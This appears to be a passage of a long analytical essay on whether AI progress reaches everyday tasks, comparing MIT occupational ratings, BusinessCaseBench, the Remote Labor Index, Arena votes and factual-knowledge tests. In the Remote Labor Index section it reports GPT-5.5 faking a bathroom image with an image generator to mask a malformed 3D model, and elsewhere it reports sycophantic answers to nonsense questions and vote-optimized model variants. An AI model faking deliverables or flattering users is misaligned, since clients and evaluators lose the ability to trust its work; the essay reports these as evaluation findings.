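Mertens and colleagues tested several explanations for the difference from METR. METR's curve could be steeper because its set includes tasks that take a few seconds, which models almost always complete, but its slope was still −0.99 without the shortest tasks. Raters may also have misjudged how long tasks take, which would flatten the curve, but their estimates would typically have to be off by a factor of more than five to turn a true slope of −1.08 into −0.27. Combining many models in one curve wasn't the main reason either, because the curves for individual models were mostly flat too.

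Careless rating could have the same effect, since someone who hardly reads the answers will give them all similar scores. The researchers rejected about 43% of their initial data, for reasons such as failed attention checks and implausibly fast responses. Among the remaining raters, the slope was almost the same for those who had failed one attention check as for those who had failed none.

The most likely explanation is that steps depend on each other more in some kinds of work than in others. In a long programming task, one wrong assumption near the start can ruin everything that follows. In a long report, a weak paragraph often leaves the rest unaffected. Mertens and colleagues suggest that a slope reflects how quickly the number of interdependent steps grows with task length. Their curves loosely fit this idea. The slope was −0.34 in architecture and engineering and −0.14 in office and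 administrative support, and in about half of the job families it was not clearly different from zero.

The study's design could also have made long tasks easier. A week-long project has to fit into a 150-word scenario and a 700-word answer, which leaves out finding the information, consulting colleagues and revising the work. The rater then judges a document that may look much like the answer to a one-hour task. The 700-word limit probably mattered little, because 84% of answers were under 600 words. But no answer involved opening files or asking anyone a question, while METR's agents often have to work with files and programs.

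### Gains across lengths and gains across fields

A flat curve shows that models improved on short and long tasks alike, but not that they improved equally in law, nursing and programming. The combined curve could have moved up evenly even if models gained a great deal in one field and nothing in another.

The researchers also compared job families, though in less detail. On tasks that both older and newer models had attempted, the models improved by similar amounts in most families, with a few exceptions. This is better evidence against the field claim than the flat curve is. But some families have few ratings, so the comparison could miss moderate differences between them.

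Differences in level are easier to measure. The table compares the March results, which Mertens and colleagues described as preliminary, with the July ones.

| Result | March 2026 version | July 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | over 17,000 | over 60,000 |
| Slope per tenfold increase in length, all models | −0.31 | −0.27 |
| Success in legal work, the lowest | 47% | 50% |
| Success in installation, maintenance and repair, the highest | 73% | 69% |
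| Time for feasible task length to double | 3.8 months | 2.7 months |

The gap between the lowest and highest job families shrank from 26 percentage points to 19 as more ratings came in. The March figure for repair work was based on only 120 ratings, so chance could easily have raised it. It also covers only text-based tasks, so a high score doesn't mean that a model can do physical repairs.

Murray takes this gap as a sign that AI is advancing at different rates across occupations in *How will AI automation hit*, a summary for MIT's business school. This confuses how well AI performs in an occupation with how much it has improved there. The comparison of job families suggests that AI improved by similar amounts in most of them.

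In these ratings, the success rate was higher in office and administrative support (64%) than in computer and mathematical jobs (56%). Task length probably explains part of the difference, because the computing tasks took people 20 hours on average and the office tasks took about three.

The choice of tasks probably raises the success rates. GPT-4 had already removed tasks for which a language model seemed of little use, and the scenarios supplied information that a worker might have to look for. The effect on gains is less clear, because leaving out work that models can't do at all would make progress look broader, but newer models may have become useful for some of the tasks that GPT-4 removed. According to Murray, Mertens also warned that the success rates don't show what share of tasks companies can or should automate today.

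A bigger problem is the age of the models rated. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was among the newest in the March version, and the July version added many ratings but no newer models. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was still about 5% a month before GPT-5 came out, and Claude Mythos Preview came out eight months after GPT-5. The ratings show that models improved at office work alongside mathematics and programming up to the middle of 2025, but not whether office work kept up afterwards. Mertens and colleagues extend the old trend to project success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030, which they regard as an upper bound.

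On one-hour tasks, large models had about the same advantage over small ones as models from 2025 had over earlier ones. Large models' advantage was greatest on short tasks, which are closer to what people usually ask in a chat. Someone who switched to a newer but smaller model might therefore have noticed no improvement.

### Business cases and newer models

In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) test newer models on BusinessCaseBench, which they built from business school teaching cases. A case describes a company's situation at length, and the reader has to decide what to do about it. In one question, the model has to advise a hospital's chief medical officer on whether to promote an excellent doctor who doesn't fit the hospital's collaborative culture. In another, it has to value a luxury carmaker and work out how a fall in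 a currency would change that value.

The test has 615 questions from 238 cases in 18 disciplines. For each question, the researchers turned the instructor's solution into a checklist of about 14 points on average. The model is given the whole case and writes one answer without tools. A second AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then marks which points the answer covers. The standard score is the average share of points covered, and the complete-answer score is the share of answers that cover every point.

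Patel and colleagues compared four OpenAI models released over about two years.

| Model | Standard score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 63.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.7% |
| GPT-5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.2% |

The total gain was 23.3 percentage points. The share of complete answers rose more, from 13.2% to 47.6%, because small improvements on each of the 14 or so points add up, as they did over the steps of Mythos's simulated network.

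Both numerical and non-numerical questions improved, but which improved more depends on the scoring. The share of complete answers rose by 36.2 percentage points on non-numerical questions and 30.4 on numerical ones, while the standard score rose by 20.8 points on non-numerical questions and 29.0 on numerical ones. Economics, accounting and finance also made some of the largest gains on the standard score, from a low start. These results don't establish that progress was mainly in calculation, and the large gains on advice, ethics and strategy are hard to explain by better arithmetic.

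Most of the progress came early. The standard score rose 16.8 points from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4.1 and 2.3 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Claude Fable 5, from the same generation as the restricted Mythos 5, scored 88.0%, while the smaller and older Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.4%. Fable led by 1.3 points on complete answers, well within the margin of error. Patel and colleagues tentatively suggest that training a model for software work does not necessarily improve this kind of analysis.

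This result best fits the complaint about invisible progress. Models in 2026 made very large gains in proofs and exploits, but their answers to business questions barely improved on this test. This may be because there was little room to improve. Taking the best of three leading models' answers to each question gives a standard score of only 92.8%, and some of the remaining points may be an instructor's personal choices that a good answer could leave out. But about half of the answers still missed at least one point, so it is hard to call the task finished.

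### Can an AI grader be trusted?

The gains on BusinessCaseBench depend on grades given by an AI judge. When Patel and colleagues repeated the grading with two other AI judges, all three ranked the leading models in the same order, although they often disagreed on individual questions. Agreement between AI judges doesn't show that people would agree with them, because the judges may share faults.

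Three annotators with experience of business-school grading checked the AI's scores. They wrote their own checklists and marked answers before seeing the AI's marks. The reported statistics cover ten assignments that all three completed. The annotators found 96% of the AI's scores acceptable or mainly acceptable, but their own scores correlated only moderately with the AI's (0.54). Ten assignments are enough to catch a plainly broken grader, but too few to tell whether it favours newer models.

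The grader also looks only for the points on the checklist. It doesn't deduct marks for false statements elsewhere, and a longer answer is more likely to mention each point. If newer models write longer answers, part of their gain could come from length. A manager reading the answer might prefer a shorter one.

The sample of models adds uncertainty. All four in the two-year comparison come from OpenAI, because the researchers could still get reliable access to its older models. With so few models, a single unusually weak or strong one would change the apparent trend. GPT-4 Turbo's low score, for example, accounts for most of the apparent slowdown after GPT-4.1. The MIT ratings are more convincing on both counts because they come from people and cover many companies' models, but they stop in August 2025.

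### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests whether an AI agent can complete a whole freelance job. The Center for AI Safety developed it with Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, it contains 240 projects collected from 358 freelancers and worth $144,000 in total. The projects include architecture, video, audio and web design. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that the typical project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

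When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in summer 2026. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

That is a gain of nearly 39 percentage points, or 3.3 in log-odds, in 13 months. In log-odds, it exceeds every gain in the earlier comparison of Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 except the one in olympiad proofs, though it took more than one generation of models. It is also much faster than the gain of 0.41 a year in MIT's ratings. So the recent large gains extend beyond mathematics, code and security.

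Some of the increase comes from better tools. In the summer round, each agent had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised its work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5. The best earlier agents did not have all of this help. Better tools are a less likely explanation for the differences within that round, although Fable 5's larger budget may have helped it score about twice as much as Opus 4.8.

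The index also leaves out improvements that fall short of a finished product. One client wanted a new model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's design was much better than those of earlier agents, but a client would still have rejected it because the prongs were roughly made. Such an improvement doesn't raise the automation rate, so the rate can jump once many projects are nearly acceptable.

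The index gives some support to MIT's result about task length. Agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, and if anything did slightly better. They could do some programming and digital art in minutes where a person would have needed hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly. The Center for AI Safety concluded that time horizons don't suit such varied work.

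It also shows that a flat curve can rise quickly, since the best rate here rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in little more than a year. Mertens and colleagues expect a rising tide to give workers several years to adapt, but the flatness of the curve determines only how an improvement is spread across short and long tasks, not how fast it comes.

The same researchers found that an AI judge can overrate newer models. They built one and adjusted it until it matched human evaluators on older agents. It then gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human evaluators, and Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, compared with 8.3%, though it ranked the agents in nearly the right order. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, while the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was badly malformed. A judge could discover this only by opening the 3D file. The problem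 may be smaller for business cases, which require only text, but an AI grader that overrates newer models would exaggerate the kind of gain that BusinessCaseBench measures.

A high automation rate doesn't mean a model can replace an employee. Fable 5.2 was one of the six models that fell short of Epoch AI's standard in Hong's test.

### Is this what people ask chatbots?

The MIT tasks come closest to ordinary use. Writing, planning and advice make up a large part of both office work and chatbot messages, and any employee with a chatbot could paste in a 150-word scenario. But people may leave out information that the scenarios supplied, and a better model can't always make up for that. Fewer than a third of ChatGPT messages are about work, so gains on job tasks are weak evidence of gains on questions about health, cooking or relationships.

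Business cases are further from everyday use, since few people give a chatbot a long account of a company and ask for a full analysis. Some of the same skills matter in smaller decisions, such as whether to take a job offer, but nobody has shown that models covering more of an instructor's checklist give better personal advice.

Very few people ask a chatbot for work as specialised as the freelance projects, such as architectural drawings or a finished advertisement. Those who do need an agent with professional software and a budget far beyond that of a free account. These projects would add almost nothing to an average weighted by number of messages, but they would count for more in one weighted by value, because clients paid about $600 per project.

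The Remote Labor Index therefore weakens the field claim more than the rarity claim. Models have improved greatly in fields such as design and video, but on jobs that few chatbot users request. The MIT ratings are better evidence against the rarity claim because they cover many routine tasks. But the ratings count every task equally, whether an office worker does it daily or once a year. Raters also reported how often each task comes up at work. Comparing gains on frequent and infrequent tasks would test the rarity claim more directly than comparing gains on short and long ones.

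## Everyday answers compared in blind votes

The raters in the MIT study judged answers to tasks from their own jobs, while visitors to the website Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena) can ask any question they like. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes before the site reveals the models' names. If models had improved only on specialised questions, voters would struggle to tell new models from old ones on other questions.

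Over several years, voters have clearly preferred the newer models. When Arena released its full history of rankings, it reported that the average score of the five best text models had risen from just over 1,000 in May 2023 to nearly 1,500 by early 2026. But the difference between one generation of models and the next is often too small for one person to notice.

### How votes become scores

Voters can choose either answer, call a tie or mark both answers as bad. Arena uses a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a single score such that the difference between two scores predicts how often one beats the other. If a model leads another by *d* points, its chance of winning is

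$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A lead of 30 points means winning about 54% of decided votes, those in which the voter picks a winner, and a lead of 100 points means winning about 64%. LMSYS (2024), the research group that started Arena, describes the 400 in the rating formula as an arbitrary number that makes the scores easier to read. The formula in its post has *e* where it should have 10, which would understate the leading model's win rate.

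These percentages help explain why people overlook improvements. If two models were 30 points apart, someone comparing them would need about 500 decided votes for a 50% chance of showing, by the usual statistical standard, that one was better. If they were 100 points apart, about 50 votes would be enough. Few people make even one such comparison, because a chatbot normally gives them one answer at a time.

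Only the differences between scores matter, since adding 100 points to every model's score would change no prediction. Arena therefore fixes the scale by giving an old model, Mixtral 8x7B, a constant score. That score is 1,114 in LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes up to July 2025, but 1,206 in LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), a ranking for hard prompts from October 2025. If the scale of the main ranking also moved, part of the rise in scores since 2023 is artificial. Even if the leaders of early 2026 scored 100 points lower, they would still win about 90% of decided votes against those of May 2023.

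Comparing models within one ranking on one date is safer. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* (2026) reproduces scores from Arena's main ranking, and Arena (2026) gives scores for creative writing.

| Ranking | Models compared | Lead in points | Expected share of decided votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard prompts, October 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) over GPT-4o (May 2024) | 152 | 71% |
| All prompts, October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon, in 1st place, over GPT-6.1 Sol, in 27th | 37 | 55% |
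| Creative writing, November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) over Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 41 | 56% |
| Creative writing, November 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) over Claude Opus 4.6 (early 2026) | 3 | 50% |

The first-ranked model would lose 45% of decided votes to the 27th-ranked model, so people can reasonably find the leading models interchangeable. In creative writing, the best model of November 2026 would win only 56% of decided votes against a leading model from a year earlier.

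Comparing Fable 5 with Opus 4.6 clearly illustrates the complaint about invisible progress. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced between the two, was far better than Opus 4.6 at olympiad proofs. Yet voters rate Fable 5's creative writing only three points above that of Opus 4.6. That gap could easily be chance, since the top model's score in Arena's (2026) creative-writing ranking from March was uncertain by 18 points either way.

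### Expert prompts

In November 2025, Arena added a separate ranking for "expert" prompts. It selects them for their specificity and the depth of reasoning they require, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025). They make up 5.5% of all prompts, while the older "hard" category includes about a third.

Models' scores are much further apart on expert prompts than on general ones. Arena's *Studying the Frontier* compares 139 models, using data from December 2025. On general prompts, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1,460 and xAI's Grok 4.1 scored 1,465, so voters had almost no preference between them. On expert prompts, Opus scored 1,545 and Grok 1,440, which means Opus would win 65% of decided votes.

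Arena defines a model's expert advantage as its expert score minus its general score. The advantage was between −13 and −39 for OpenAI's GPT-4 family, and between +14 and +35 for GPT-5 and the company's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. OpenAI's newer models therefore gained 27 to 74 points more on expert prompts than on general ones. Opus 4.5 had the highest advantage of any model at +85, well over 100 points above GPT-4o's.

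This result supports the claim that progress falls on questions few people ask, but some newer models improved more for general users than for experts. Grok's expert advantage fell from +22 in Grok 4 to −25 in Grok 4.1, so the later version gained 47 points more on general prompts than on expert ones. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also had a smaller expert advantage (+9) than the Gemini 2.5 models before it (+14 to +40).

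Expert prompts are both rare and hard, so they can't show whether gains fall on rare questions or on hard ones. The people who write them may also be better at judging the answers. If two answers about a tax rule differ in a detail that only an accountant would notice, most voters will choose for other reasons, and the models' scores will be close. A small gap on general prompts could therefore mean that the answers are equally good or that voters can't tell which is better.

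### Gains since 2024 by kind of prompt

Arena scores measure which of two answers people prefer, but the preferred answer can still be useless. Votes that mark both answers as bad are better evidence of this. In the talk *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, Gostev (2026), an Arena employee, used these votes to track users' dissatisfaction over time. He counted only comparisons between the 25 best models, so that weak models would not distort the result.

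Before reasoning models appeared in late 2024, voters rejected both answers in about 17% to 20% of comparisons. The rate fell to about 12% after the release of OpenAI's o1 and to about 9% by early 2026. On expert software prompts, it fell from 23.5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 13% in the first quarter of 2026.

The two declines are about the same size. The rate fell by 8 to 11 percentage points for all prompts and by 10.5 for expert software. About half of the rejections disappeared for all prompts, and 45% for expert software. If progress had been concentrated on specialised questions, the decline should have been much smaller across all prompts, so this counts against the claim.

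The overall figure includes coding and mathematics, but they probably can't explain most of the fall in rejections. In mid-2025, coding made up about 26% of Arena's prompts and mathematics about 7%. If rejections fell by 10.5 points on all coding prompts, as they did on expert software, and from 26% to 9% in mathematics, the two would account for about four points of the overall decline. The other four to seven points would have to come from the remaining two-thirds of prompts, where the rejection rate would have fallen by 6 to 11 points.

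Progress still differed between fields. Gostev reports that mathematics started at 25% to 27% and then improved greatly, while creative writing improved less. Among expert prompts, dissatisfaction fell sharply on quantitative questions but much less in medicine, finance and law. Expert questions about law are as specialised as those about physics, and few people ask either, so rarity and difficulty explain this difference poorly, and the field claim fits it better. Gostev guesses that developers have concentrated less on medicine, finance and law.

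The rejection rates also probably understate the improvement, because people now ask harder questions than they did in 2023 and expect more. The size of this effect may differ between fields.

A pair counts toward the 9% rate only if both answers are bad, so the share of individual answers that are bad could be higher. If two models failed independently, each would have to give a bad answer 30% of the time to produce that rate. If they always failed on the same prompts, each would fail 9% of the time. The true figure is probably in between. Either number is hard to reconcile with Altman's remark that models had "saturated" chat, at least for the questions people bring to Arena.

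### Who votes

Arena's voters don't ask what most people ask, although Arena introduces its text ranking by asking which model is best at "everyday chat". Coding made up 25.8% of prompts in the data LMArena published for mid-2025, compared with about 4% of ChatGPT messages. Mathematics made up 6.9% of the prompts and creative writing 11.7%, and 37.3% counted as hard. These categories overlap, so a difficult programming question counts as both coding and hard. The coding figure is probably a little high, because LMArena later removed prompts that only looked like code.

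Arena has no category for ordinary advice or for looking things up, so its rankings don't directly show the gain on everyday prompts. The main ranking comes closest, but it gives programming about six times the weight that programming has in ChatGPT use. If newer models improved more at coding than at advice, their lead in the main ranking would be larger than the lead a typical user sees.

Voting conditions also differ from normal use. Only 17.8% of the prompts continued an earlier exchange. About 70% of votes came at the start of a session, and later votes were unusual because Arena replaces both models after each vote and gives the new ones the winning answer. Someone who has discussed a health problem with the same chatbot for a month may care about its memory and consistency, which a vote on one answer can't measure.

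Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival to Arena's ranking. In September 2025, GPT-5 Chat, the version of GPT-5 for conversation, was in first place on Showdown. A month later, on Arena's hard prompts, it scored 1,445, against 1,448 for a version of GPT-4o from March. GPT-5 looks like a clear improvement in one ranking but not in the other, and the two use different prompts and voters.

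### Style and models built to win votes

Voters can be swayed by how an answer looks, so LMSYS (2024) introduced a correction for length and for the number of headings, bold phrases and list items. It estimates how much each feature helps an answer win and removes that effect from the model's score. With the correction, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to a tie for first place on hard prompts, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B climbed to third.

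The correction can also remove credit that a model deserves. Arena points out that an answer may be both longer and better because it explains its reasoning. The correction also can't remove everything that wins votes without helping the user. There is no simple way to count confidence or flattery, and a voter who doesn't check the facts may choose the answer that sounds right.

The strongest criticism is that some developers get more access to the site than others. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied two million votes on 243 models and found that some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than a third. Most of the researchers work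 or worked at Cohere, which competes on Arena, and they disclose this.

Picking the highest-scoring of many versions affects rankings more than long-term gains. If 27 versions were equally good and each score had a margin of error of seven points, the highest score would be about seven points too high by chance. That would raise the expected share of votes by only one percentage point. Arena now marks a score picked this way as preliminary until the public version has collected enough new votes, according to its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. Developers may still test several versions.

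Training on Arena's data could have a much larger effect. In an experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%. Its win rate on a test built from Arena prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. By Arena's formula, that is equivalent to about 200 points, more than the gap between GPT-4o and Opus 4.1 on hard prompts. Some of this improvement may be real, since practice on people's questions should help a model answer them. But some may come from learning what Arena's voters like, and those gains might not carry over to other users.

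Meta entered a different version of Llama 4 in Arena from the one it released to the public. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Arena described the entered version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The public version ranked 82nd on hard prompts in October 2025.

Voters may also reward a model for agreeing when it should object. Gostev built a separate test of about 155 nonsensical questions, such as how much a software team's release schedule depends on the way it indents its code. A good answer says the question makes no sense. Claude models improved markedly from Sonnet 4.5 onwards, but OpenAI's and Google's models went along with the nonsense about half the time and showed no steady improvement. More reasoning sometimes made the answers worse. The questions sound technical, but people who ask confused questions about money or health also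 need a chatbot to correct them.

### GPT-4o and the quality of writing

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, often because they missed the older model's warmer tone, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. GPT-5 was much better at mathematics and programming, but that did little for people who valued ChatGPT as a companion or a writing partner. The episode shows that a change of tone can matter more to some people than a large gain in ability. It doesn't show that most users preferred GPT-4o, because the protesters were not a representative sample.

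Blind votes suggest that the protests reflected more than habit or attachment to a name. On hard prompts in October 2025, the March version of GPT-4o was level with GPT-5, even with GPT-5 set to high reasoning. In Arena's creative-writing ranking of November 2026, GPT-4o ranks 92nd of 425 models, ahead of GPT-5 Chat at 138th and GPT-5 with high reasoning at 163rd. Models in the middle of the ranking are close together, so the differences in quality may be modest.

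OpenAI's next models did not improve steadily either. With high reasoning, GPT-5.1 ranks 83rd for creative writing and GPT-5.2 ranks 145th. The drop is consistent with Altman's admission that OpenAI had "screwed up" GPT-5.2's writing. GPT-4.5, from February 2025, ranks above both at 71st.

Models from Anthropic, Google and Meta did better, taking all of the top 15 places for creative writing. Someone who used only ChatGPT may therefore have seen little improvement in its writing between early 2025 and the release of GPT-5.2, while someone who switched to a newer Claude or Gemini model would have been more likely to notice one.

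## Factual questions, common and obscure

Arena's voters may prefer a confident wrong answer if they don't check the facts, so their votes are a weak test of accuracy. Questions with one short correct answer are a better test, and researchers can sort them by how well known their subjects are. The question of when a village bridge opened is as easy to understand as the same question about the Golden Gate Bridge, but far fewer people will ask it.

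### Why models know less about obscure subjects

During training, a model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text, and each round of predictions slightly adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. A fact that appears in thousands of documents influences these adjustments thousands of times, while a fact that appears in two documents has little effect. A model may be able to rederive a formula it has lost, but it can't use reasoning to recover a fact that nothing else implies, such as the year a bridge opened.

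Models can also store only a limited number of facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites experiments in which models stored roughly two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Storing a year between 1500 and 2025 takes about nine bits, because there are about 500 possibilities and 2⁹ is 512. Larger models have room for more such facts, including some that rarely appear in the training text.

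A model may not know every fact about a famous subject. Li tested models on places and institutions such as museums, universities and bridges, and measured fame by how many language editions of Wikipedia covered each one. For the most famous group, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding or opening year only 47% of the time. A bridge's name may appear on thousands of pages, but few of them include the year it opened.

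Popular topics can also be harder for models than academic ones. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) tested 30 models on French trivia, and the models did better on history and geography than on music, films, people and news. Many of them are far smaller than frontier models, so the gap may be narrower at the frontier.

*Beyond Questions* (2026) measured the effect of popularity using 600 subjects, 200 from each of three popularity groups. It based popularity on the number of statements about a subject in Wikidata, a public database of facts. GPT-5.4 recalled 24% of the reference facts about the least popular subjects, 29% for the middle group and 39% for the most popular. The share of its statements that were correct varied much less, from 76% for the least popular subjects to 79% for the most popular. GPT-5.4 therefore gave less information about obscure subjects but was only slightly less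 accurate.

*The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) also found more mistakes on obscure subjects. When GPT-5 wrote longer texts, its factual scores were between 0.74 and 0.88 for popular subjects and between 0.50 and 0.63 for obscure ones.

### Gains across model generations

Li's study also compares several generations of models. It began with Li and some colleagues asking new models, over about three years, what they knew about Hackergame, a yearly hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024 GPT-4o's answer was right that the contest existed, but the challenge names it gave were made up. Nine months later Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real ones. By April 2026 several models could name challenges from more than one year.

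For the full study, Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity and tested 201 models on them. The best models already answered nearly all the questions in the two easiest tiers correctly. In the sixth tier, GPT-5 scored 43.9% and GPT-5.5, released less than a year later, scored 67.4%. GPT-5.5's overall score, the average of the seven tiers, was 6.8 points higher than GPT-5's. The sixth tier accounts for about half of that gain, and the other six tiers rose by an average of four points.

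The gains were therefore much larger for obscure subjects, but the way Li built the tiers explains part of the difference. Li sorted the questions by which of six reference models could answer them. The sixth tier contains questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro could answer and Kimi K2.5, a model with a trillion parameters, could not. Gains at the frontier were likely to appear there because older models had failed these questions and newer ones had a reasonable chance of answering them. The tiers still follow obscurity, as the median citation count for computer scientists in the test falls from 6,859 in the third tier to 325 in the seventh.

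Models don't always improve most on obscure facts. *LMEnt* (2025) trained small models of several sizes on the same text. The larger ones were better at facts that appeared often, but hardly better at rare ones. Together, the two studies suggest that models learn common facts first and improve more on rarer ones once they have little left to gain on the common ones. Gains in mathematics followed the same order.

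Progress on facts was also less steady than progress in mathematics. GPT-5 scored 75.8% overall, but GPT-5.1 through GPT-5.4 scored between 68% and 72%. Only GPT-5.5 clearly passed GPT-5, with 82.6%. Someone who asked about obscure subjects could have been right to think ChatGPT had become worse.

Model size may explain why. Li compared 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and found that newer models stored no more factual knowledge than older ones of the same size. Scores on GPQA Diamond, the test of graduate-level science, rose by about two percentage points a month at a fixed size. Developers have found ways to get better reasoning from the same number of parameters, but not ways to store more facts in them. This supports the field claim, because a developer can release a cheaper model that is better at mathematics but no better at recalling facts.

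Even a large gain on obscure facts adds little to the average gain *G*. About 20% of ChatGPT messages are requests for information. If one in ten of those were about something as obscure as Li's sixth tier, a gain of 23.5 points on those questions would raise *G* by about half a point.

### Knowing, looking up and declining to guess

A chatbot can become more reliable on facts by knowing more of them, by looking them up, or by admitting when it doesn't know. A new model can improve in one of these ways and get worse in another.

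To know a fact, a model must both store it and be able to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts in its test but often failed to recall them, especially the obscure ones. Reasoning before answering helped the models recall many of the facts they had missed. Reasoning helped less in Li's tests, raising scores by 2.3 points on average and making no difference in the most obscure tier. Li's hardest questions are probably about facts the models never stored, which reasoning can't recover.

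A model that can use a search engine relies less on memory. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* found that Wikipedia search results made smaller models' English texts about obscure subjects more accurate. But a model still has to find the right page and read it correctly, which ChatGPT failed to do with Evans's census table. It also needs some knowledge to search well. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) point out in *AA-Omniscience* that a model that doesn't recognise an acronym may search for the wrong thing.

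Declining to guess can make a model look less knowledgeable. Claude Opus's score on Li's test, which gives no credit for "I don't know", fell from 73.5% in version 4.6 to 61.9% in version 4.8. Li attributes the fall mostly to more frequent refusals. The newer model would have been worse for a user who wanted as many right answers as possible, but might have been better for one who wanted to avoid false answers.

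The AA-Omniscience test measures knowledge and guessing separately. Jackson and colleagues, at the testing company Artificial Analysis, built it from 6,000 difficult questions in fields such as law, health and engineering. One asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. Models have to answer without searching, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. The test's hallucination rate is the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model guesses:

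$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{declined}}$$

Models' factual knowledge has improved a great deal. In November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 shared the best accuracy, at 39%. Artificial Analysis later reported 57% for GPT-5.5, and then 67% for Claude Fable 5.1. In October 2026, the company removed questions that had become too easy and corrected faulty ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Most models scored lower on the new set, but Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of it correctly.

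Guessing varies much more between companies. The rates in the table are Artificial Analysis' figures from autumn 2026. Effort is the setting for how much a model reasons before it answers. The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the one for Argon comes from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Artificial Analysis reported the other two in late October, when it ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first overall.

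| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The setting matters too, since Carbon's rate was only 4% at medium effort.

GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest hallucination rate in the table, but only Fable 5.2 is more accurate on the test. A strong model can have a high rate because the formula leaves out every question it answers correctly. Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly, and its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67. It must therefore have answered about 12% wrongly, and since it failed to answer 21% correctly, its hallucination rate is about 57%. In November 2025, GPT-5 had a rate of 81% and answered about 49% of the questions wrongly. The questions have changed since then, but the share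 of wrong answers has clearly fallen much further than the hallucination rate.

A model that knows very little can also have a low rate. The tiny LFM3-1.7B has one of the lowest, at 8%, and a model that declined every question would score 0%.

Training can encourage guessing as well. Suppose a model has a chance *q* of guessing right. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess is worth *q* points on average, so guessing always pays. If a wrong answer costs a point, a guess is worth

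$$q - (1-q) = 2q - 1$$

and pays only when *q* is above one half. Most tests use the first kind of scoring, which, Jackson and colleagues argue, reinforces overconfidence in training. A developer that trains for high scores on such tests can end up with a model that knows more and guesses just as readily. Some facts also make guessing easier than others. In Li's tests, models gave wrong answers to 37% to 47% of questions about founding years but to fewer than 1% of those about capitals, perhaps because any plausible year looks like an answer.

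### Errors on common questions

AI services still have plenty of room to improve on some common questions. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven of them, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's most frequent search suggestions. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of October's answers about how to vote stated a wrong or outdated fact. About 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

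Voting rules differ between states and change between elections, so a model may have learned a rule that no longer applies, even though the rules are not obscure. The services searched the web and gave about ten citations per answer over the whole study, but some answers were still out of date.

By Gardner's figures, a third of Claude's answers about voting were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Since ChatGPT has far more users than Claude, voters who asked a chatbot probably saw fewer errors on average than the 14% suggests. According to NPR, Anthropic replied that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it had found similar results on Claude's website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

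In three states, the researchers also asked some questions in Spanish, and 32% of the voting answers were a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

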